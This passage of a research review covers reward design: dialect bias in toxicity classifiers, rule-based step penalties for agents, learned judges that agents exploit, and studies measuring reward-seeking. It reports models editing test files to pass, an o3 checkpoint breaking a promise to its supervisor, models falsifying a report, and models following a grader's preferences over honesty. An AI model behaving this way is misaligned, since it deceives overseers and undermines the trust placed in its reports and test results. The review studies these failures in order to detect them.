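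Results were better with a balanced set, which also included pairs that penalised exaggerated dialect and dialect the user had not used. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this set increased dialect matching without a detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English. The pairs address the policy's choice of dialect, but they don't test whether it can distinguish a friendly remark from an insult.

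According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), the third source remains even with perfect labels, because a classifier can amplify a correlation in its data. The paper proposes adversarial training, which discourages the classifier from using signs of AAE. This approach suits ordinary AAE grammar, but it conflicts with the fix for annotators, who became more lenient because they knew the dialect. A classifier that can't use dialect loses a clue to whether a reclaimed word is meant in a friendly way.

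A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AAE messages are abusive, and a shared threshold flags 80 of those and 414 of the 900 harmless ones. A higher threshold for AAE might cut the false alarms to 81 but catch only 40 of the abusive messages. Sabadin and colleagues warn about this loss of protection, since the people it affects often speak the same dialect. If a developer reports only false alarms, a system that misses most abuse in a language can appear to treat its speakers fairly.

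The equivalent in a reward is to add a fixed number of points to every AAE answer. This could offset a general penalty on the dialect, but it can't correct the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found. It also needs a dialect detector, which a policy could learn to trigger with a few typical words.

### Whether the text alone can settle it

All these repairs assume that a text has a correct label. Sap and colleagues conclude from their annotation experiment that text alone doesn't determine whether something is offensive. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which many prominent drag queens' accounts were rated more toxic than those of white nationalists, because the classifier scored mock insults as hostile. They also invent an example of a message that could be harmful without sounding hostile. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an older sibling planning a surprise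 or from an adult grooming a child.

Welbl and colleagues reply that a member of a group can safely use a reclaimed slur, but a language model belongs to no group. They therefore don't consider such words safe in generated text, though they allow for exceptions. This is a good reason to penalise a model for greeting someone with a slur, but it doesn't justify penalising AAE grammar, the word "gay", or a slur in a quotation that the user has asked the model to translate. It also doesn't apply to classifiers that judge what users write.

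Penalising dialect in a model's replies may still have a separate justification. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* cites research in which native speakers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exaggerated dialect features in a way that seemed mocking. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. These are reasons to avoid bad imitations and unwanted familiarity, but a reward model that scores any AAE text lower doesn't detect either.

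Someone still has to decide whose reaction defines an insult. Sabadin and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) for the finding that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. Averaging the ratings of whoever happens to do the labelling is therefore not neutral. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of annotators, and that experts show similar biases.

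Giving more weight to the judgments of people a text is about, or whose dialect it uses, would address the most obvious errors. These people would not always agree, however, and answers also depend on how the question is worded. When given no information about dialect, Sap and colleagues' annotators rated 42.5% of African American English tweets as offensive to someone, but only 26.9% as offensive to themselves. A classifier trained on answers to the first question would penalise far more text than one trained on answers to the second, even if both predicted their labels correctly.

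## Penalties on the steps an agent takes

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database, running a command or issuing a refund. It can reach the right result and still break a rule on the way. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that refunds the correct amount without first checking that the order is eligible. The customer gets the same money and message as after a proper refund.

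*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success. In its customer-service tests, about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks involved at least one violation. These violations include failures to follow the user's intent or answer a question, so not all of these runs broke a procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted only procedural violations and found at least one in 48 of 58 runs of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had full marks on a similar benchmark.

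A reward based only on the result gives all these runs full marks. If skipping a step saves time or avoids a failure, training will favour skipping it. A developer who cares about the step therefore has to score it separately.

### Scoring each action by rule

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, add a penalty for individual actions to the reward for the outcome. They have in mind agents that make phone calls for a user, which shouldn't ring outside business hours or skip a bank's identity check. Training on real calls would be slow and expensive, so they used simulated system administration and customer service instead. The agent had to follow rules such as these:

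- Check that a precondition holds before acting.
- Don't repeat a request that has just met with a refusal.
- Read a file or record before changing it.

An ordinary program checks these rules. It looks at the proposed action and the state of the environment just before it, and gives the action a path score of −λ if it breaks a rule, +β if it meets an outstanding requirement, and 0 otherwise. The training signal is then

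signal for an action = outcome score of the whole attempt + path score of that action

after separate normalisation of the two parts. The penalty applies only to the tokens of the offending action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of its forty steps was the bad one. In a related experiment on file tasks, folding the path scores into one total for the whole attempt doubled the number of attempts the agent needed to learn.

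The path score also helps when every attempt at a task gets the same outcome reward. Like GRPO, this method learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so the outcome reward provides no training signal when all four attempts fail. If two of them ran a forbidden command, with a penalty of 1 point each, the path scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and training favours the two attempts that didn't run it. The same happens when all four attempts succeed but two broke a rule.

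### What the penalty changed

On the simulated tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the path score, almost all attempts were free of violations and success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The number of repeated runs (seeds) is unclear because Li and Shi's chart gives three in its title and five in its caption.

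They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where the agent works through real shell commands and the program penalises destructive ones, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. These are the averages and standard deviations over five seeds:

| | Outcome only | Outcome and step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
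| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and every penalised seed had fewer violations than every unpenalised one. The agent's productive actions tripled, so it did not reduce violations by doing less.

The evidence that the penalty does not lower the success rate is much weaker. Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, and with this much variation between seeds, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop in the success rate by half. Li and Shi acknowledge that the method still needs testing on a more capable model.

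### Why a penalty alone teaches the agent to do nothing

Li and Shi's second design rule is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. An invented example shows why. An agent earns 1 point for success and loses 0.5 for each violation:

| Policy | Chance of success | Average violations | Outcome only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
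| Skip the required check | 80% | 1 | **0.80** | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Make the check, with occasional slips | 70% | 0.1 | 0.70 | −0.05 | **0.65** |

An agent rewarded only for the outcome scores better by skipping the check. If it is only penalised for mistakes, it is better off doing nothing. An agent that never made mistakes would score zero whether it acted or not, but one that is still learning makes some, so every attempt lowers its expected score.

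Li and Shi observed this collapse when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. They compared five signals, with three seeds each. When the only signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error, success fell to essentially zero on every seed. No run collapsed with any of the three signals that gave only credit, such as credit for reducing the number of goals left to prove. When the penalty was combined with credit, two runs collapsed and the third reached 100% success.

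This is good evidence that an agent can't learn from a penalty alone. It is less informative about penalties in deployed agents, because failed proof steps are a poor target for a penalty. They harm nobody, and even good mathematicians try steps that don't work. An agent can avoid calling at midnight and still finish its task, but it can't avoid every error while it learns to prove theorems. The sweep also doesn't directly test the recommended remedy, because none of its five signals combined the penalty with a plain outcome reward.

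### Credit for compliance

The outcome reward prevents the collapse only if the agent succeeds often enough. Suppose the agent in the table is a beginner that makes the check but solves only 2% of its tasks. With both rewards, its expected score is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so doing nothing is again the best policy. Adding a credit of 0.1 for the check, which the agent earns in nine attempts out of ten, raises the expected score to 0.06, so trying is better than doing nothing.

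That is the argument for Li and Shi's third rule, which pairs each penalty with credit for the compliant action. In their tests, removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable. They give credit only for meeting an outstanding requirement, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a check. They also fade out the path score once the agent complies reliably.

Credit can't reinforce an action the agent never tries, so the fourth rule is that the agent must have some chance of trying the compliant behaviour. Li and Shi tested this with a protected file. The agent had to read an access list and request access before writing to the file. If it didn't, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero, including DAPO, which discards groups of attempts with identical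 outcomes and samples new ones. Adding one example of the correct procedure raised the success rate on new tasks to 100%.

A developer might give the rules strict priority over reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends this because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Its agent estimates future violations and future reward separately, keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. This gives firmer protection, but in the table the agent would do nothing, because 0 expected violations is fewer than 0.1. The method needs either a rule that also counts inaction as a violation or some tolerance for small risks.

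### Does a learned judge only move the problem?

The fourth rule also requires the penalised action to be one that a program can verify. Li and Shi argue that the agent would exploit a learned judge of compliance instead. To test this, they replaced the rule program with a critic, a copy of the agent's own model that judged whether each action complied. They ran each version with three seeds on customer service tasks, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

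With penalties from the rule program, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per attempt and solved 33% of its tasks. With penalties from the critic, the agent averaged 0.94 violations and solved none, even though the critic flagged every violation that the program found and 94% of its flags were correct. The agent did just as badly with a frozen copy of the critic, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the 6% of flags that were false rather than to the critic changing during training.

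These results are less reliable than Li and Shi suggest. They write that the rule worked on every seed, but an average of 0.38 violations with a standard deviation of 0.44 over three seeds means that at least one seed had about 0.7 or more. One perfect seed and two complete failures would produce the reported success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. The frozen critic rules out one explanation but doesn't establish the other, which could be tested directly by adding the same share of false positives to the rule program. An agent's failure to learn from a signal also doesn't show that it has learned to exploit that signal.

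Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of exploitation in *PROBE*. They trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its 20 policies, and rewarded it for each violation. Programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language model judge helped check the other four. One of those four required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Under one training method, the number of violations of this policy reported by the judge rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a programmed check later confirmed none of them.

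The judge was poor to begin with. On 208 cases from the four policies, its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators only 39.6% of the time, while the annotators, both study authors, agreed with each other almost perfectly. A better judge might have held up for longer. Mishra and colleagues also rewarded their model for violations, so it gained from false accusations. An agent penalized for violations would gain from the ones the judge misses, so it would have the same incentive to find the judge's mistakes.

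One fix is to keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, cites the WebRL system as an example. However, the survey describes keeping a judge reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

### Which checker finds more faults

A learned judge can still find faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Mohammadi compared the two on a simulated support desk by taking correct runs and inserting one fault into each, 50 of each kind. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter model with instructions to check every step:

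| Fault | Found by eight programmed rules | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 50 |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 |
| Policy lookup for an invented product | 50 | 50 |
| Stops before acting or replying | 50 | 48 |
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0 | 9 |
| False alarms in 100 correct runs | 0 | 0 |

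The judge found more faults overall than the rules did. Mohammadi filled one of the two gaps in the rules by adding a rule that required the tools in a fixed order. The new rule caught all 50 skipped policy lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. The 14-billion-parameter judge did less well on natural mistakes, flagging only six of 13 runs in which a real agent stopped too early.

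Judges seem weakest on the faults that step penalties are most needed for. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on web agents' runs that experts had labeled. It measured F1, which combines the share of faults a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. Language model judges scored 84–90% on needless repetition but only 27–34% on unintended side effects. Few runs in the test had side effects, so the exact figures are uncertain.

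Programs also make mistakes when they check results. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which supplied those expert labels, the official rules counted only 55.9% of the successful runs as successes, sometimes because the answer didn't match the expected wording exactly. Giving programs better access can help. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Wei, Ma and colleagues wrote programs that inspect the internal state of desktop applications, and these agreed with human reviewers more often than a language model judge did. For training, a rule that misses some violations may still be better than a judge that finds more, if the agent can exploit the judge's errors more easily. No agent was trained against both kinds of checker in Mohammadi's study or in these comparisons.

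### Permission in letter and in spirit

Some rules can't be written as a program. Suppose a user tells an agent to do whatever it takes to get her home tonight. A program can check that she owns the credit card and that the ticket is refundable, but not whether she would accept a $900 fare.

Li and Shi encountered this problem in airline customer service. With the outcome reward alone, the agent's average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50. When they added rules about what the airline permits, such as never changing a basic economy booking, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.35. The rules excluded forbidden changes but gave no information about which permitted change the customer wanted. Results were even worse with general rules about the order of steps, because the agent learned to avoid any action that might break one.

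A critic from the same model family recognised these failures afterwards better than the rules did, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.23. But training on its judgements left the reward at zero. Its judgements might therefore be more useful for choosing which runs a person reviews than as a reward.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) separates objective rules, such as never paying a certain account, from subjective ones, such as never paying people the user dislikes. It uses programs to search an agent's log for violations of the objective rules. On three benchmarks, these programs found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many of the misses occurred because the necessary information, such as the user's permission, appeared only in conversation. Changing the software to record permissions and other relevant facts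 as structured data raised the detection rate to 79.8% and the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 7.4%.

Asking the user to approve each exact action can therefore turn part of a subjective rule into an objective one. The woman who wants to get home could see the $900 fare and press a button to approve it. This works well for a few important decisions, but someone who gets fifty such requests in an afternoon may stop reading them, and the fifty valid approvals in the log would then be little evidence of what the user wanted.

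Where a written approval can't replace judgement, a learned judge may be the only practical checker, and its quality depends on what it can inspect. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a judge that opens an agent's spreadsheets and presentations, runs calculations on them, and checks whether they meet each requirement. On 2,464 requirements from investment-banking tasks, it reached an F1 of 0.864 at finding the unmet ones. That is far better than the judges of side effects, but they graded finished work and didn't train an agent against the judge.

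### Exact checks on the wrong action

A program can detect an action correctly every time and still penalise the wrong thing. For example, a rule against one deletion command would penalise an agent for using it to clear a temporary folder, but not for erasing customer records with a short Python script. The second error is more worrying in training, because an agent penalised for the command but not the script is more likely to learn to use the script.

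Credit for compliance has the same weakness. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to repair software. They gave it credit for running tests and making edits, and penalised it for repeating a failed command or leaving an edit untested. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other, and the penalised actions nearly disappeared, but the agent still repaired essentially no bugs. Li and Shi regard the new habits as a possible first step towards success in a stronger model, which is reasonable, since good engineers test their edits. However, the program gives a pointless edit followed by a pointless test the same credit as real work.

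Counterfactual pairs can expose such a rule before training begins. A developer could compare the penalties for running a deletion command on a temporary folder, running the same command on the only copy of a customer database, and deleting that database with a different command. If the first two get the same penalty and the third gets none, the rule is responding to the command rather than the damage.

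## Models that respond to what they think the grader prefers

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a reward that tracks its target perfectly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. In every training level, however, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right.

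An agent that only runs right hits some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels in the game CoinRun, while a program that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Running right and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so the reward did not distinguish colour from shape. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

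Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

### Approval as a stand-in for the target

Language models can learn to follow the grader's approval, which is much harder to separate from the target. If a developer wants honest answers and the grader rewards them, a model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards will write the same answers and get the same scores. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it. But if the developer adds cases in which honesty and the grader's judgement differ, the model that follows the grader will get the reward, because the grader assigns it.

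In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

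Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without any notion of a grader, and a coding model might skip difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. The definition of reward-seeking covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals.

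*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a simple example. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader prefers by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers that treat an invented claim as true, and the model under test is trained on them. One set of documents says that OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to explicit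 loops. The documents describe only the grader's preferences and never how AI models respond to them, so that the model under test cannot just imitate the models described.

Giving a model a belief about only the grader produced ambiguous results, because a model that then starts to write comprehensions may be following the grader or may have concluded that users want them too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation.

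The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority with the opposite preference, and train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and, for example, users prefer its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers f)

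If 70% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means that the two authorities influence the model equally, which is possible even if both influence it strongly.

When averaging over several features, the researchers use log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. On this scale, a rise from 30% to 70% is the same size as a rise from 90% to 98%, about 1.69.

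The other authorities were users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law that served as a control. Besides comprehensions versus loops, the features were single versus double quotation marks, and catching errors versus stopping when one occurs. The researchers chose these features because neither option is the right one, so a shift should show whose preference the model is following.

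### Trying the method on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, each of which they had trained to please one authority. On short Python problems, every version favoured its own authority. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

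The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On three of the four coding tests, its average gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader from the start. This is plausible, because the training moved the gap towards users on all four tests. Even so, the result suggests the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at showing which authority a single version favours.

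Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to cheat. Their reward depended only on passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. The documents contained none of the tricks the models had learned, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

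### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 released to the public. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

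On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or EU law. For each pair, the researchers estimated a probability of more than 99.9% that the gap grew. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew against every opponent on short Python problems, but on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown was only 17%. These probabilities account only for randomness in sampling answers, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuning run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

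A preference for certain quotation marks does no harm, so the researchers ran a similar comparison with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the roles were reversed. The model then got a coding task that it could finish only with a particular editing tool, but to get the necessary rights it had to promise its supervisor never to use that tool. It broke the promise in these shares of attempts:

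| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach the model to break promises. It already did so in most attempts, and it mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect this happened because both sets drew attention to honesty. The experiment used only the grader and the leadership, so unlike the style tests, it has no comparison with pairs that leave out the grader.

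### Why a statement in the prompt is a weaker test

Putting claims about what the grader prefers in the model's prompt would take far fewer resources than fine-tuning, but the model may not believe them because they are false and often odd. A capable model may also recognise the stated conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants.

The researchers tried prompts anyway and got unstable results. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons when the user's message stated the conflict. When the researchers added a short label that tends to make models reason about being tested, GPT-5.5 favoured the other authority by 9 and 5 points. The early o3 checkpoint often had a larger gap than the later one, but the order depended on where the conflict appeared in the prompt. Five other prompt-based tests also gave conflicting results about which checkpoint was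 more reward-seeking.

Part of the case against prompts is circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase during training, so they fault the prompts for not showing an increase. Someone who doubted the increase could instead fault the fine-tuning method for disagreeing with the prompts. GPT-5.5's reversal is better evidence against prompts, because a measure that changes sign when someone adds one line is unreliable whatever the true trend. The late o3 checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which could shrink its gaps in any prompt-based test.

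### Could the fine-tuning create the effect?

Fine-tuning has its own weakness because it produces a new model, and training on thousands of documents about graders could make any model pay more attention to graders. If this were the only cause, the early and late checkpoints should respond about equally, because they trained on the same documents. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership should also have favoured the grader, but it didn't. Fine-tuning may still inflate the gaps, and the researchers did not compare the models before and after fine-tuning on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

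The late checkpoint may also just be better at recalling the documents unprompted. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned the documents' claims more often while working. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned those claims rose from about 1% to 11% among the longest fifth of texts on ten of the tasks.

To control for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual group.

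Better recall may not be an alternative to reward-seeking. On the four original coding tests, the checkpoints' reasoning almost never mentioned the preferences of users, the leadership or EU law. A model that thinks of its grader while writing ordinary code, when nobody has mentioned one, meets part of the definition of reward-seeking.

Another possible explanation is that training made the documents about the grader more believable to the model. After long training on graded coding problems, a model might find it plausible that a grader checks quotation marks and absurd that OpenAI's leadership cares about them. Such a shift could explain changes between checkpoints, although Højmark and colleagues write that differences between the documents cannot. They asked two checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with a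 similar drop for all four authorities. They consider this weak evidence, because such ratings may not reflect what a model learns from training on the documents.

The researchers also searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model had recognised the claims as planted. They found one such answer, from a model trained to cheat, but the search could only detect doubts the models wrote down. They have not yet compared the grader with Python's official style guide, which would test whether the model favours the grader only because grading is closer to programming than law or company policy is.

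Even if a model does follow its grader, the grader gap doesn't show why. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives similar to a desire for reward are at least as plausible as that desire and carry different risks.

### What a good test result is worth

Honesty tests of the late checkpoint could give very different results depending on what the model believed the test rewarded. A good result could therefore come from an honest model or from one that has correctly guessed what the test rewards. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two, just as more preference pairs of the same kind cannot show whether a learned penalty tracks harm or a trigger word.

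Penalising the bad behaviour that a test reveals may not help either. A reward-seeking model can stop the behaviour because it has learned more about what the grader rewards, and still misbehave where it believes the grader wants something else. This is true even when a program applies step penalties without error. The goblin habit spread beyond the prompt that had earned it a reward, but a reward-seeking model might behave well only where it expects a reward.

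It is uncertain how far this applies to models in public use, because the increase comes from one training run of one model family and was measured mostly on short coding tasks. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might mainly teach a model what safety graders reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one. But a model can be aware of a grader without following its preferences.

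A small gap in a new model would also be hard to interpret. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents had not changed its beliefs. More capable models may learn to recognise planted beliefs. The gap is therefore more useful for following one model through training than for certifying that it is safe. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could warn a developer that the grader is rewarding something unintended, but they have not tested whether the warning would come early enough for the developer to correct the problem.
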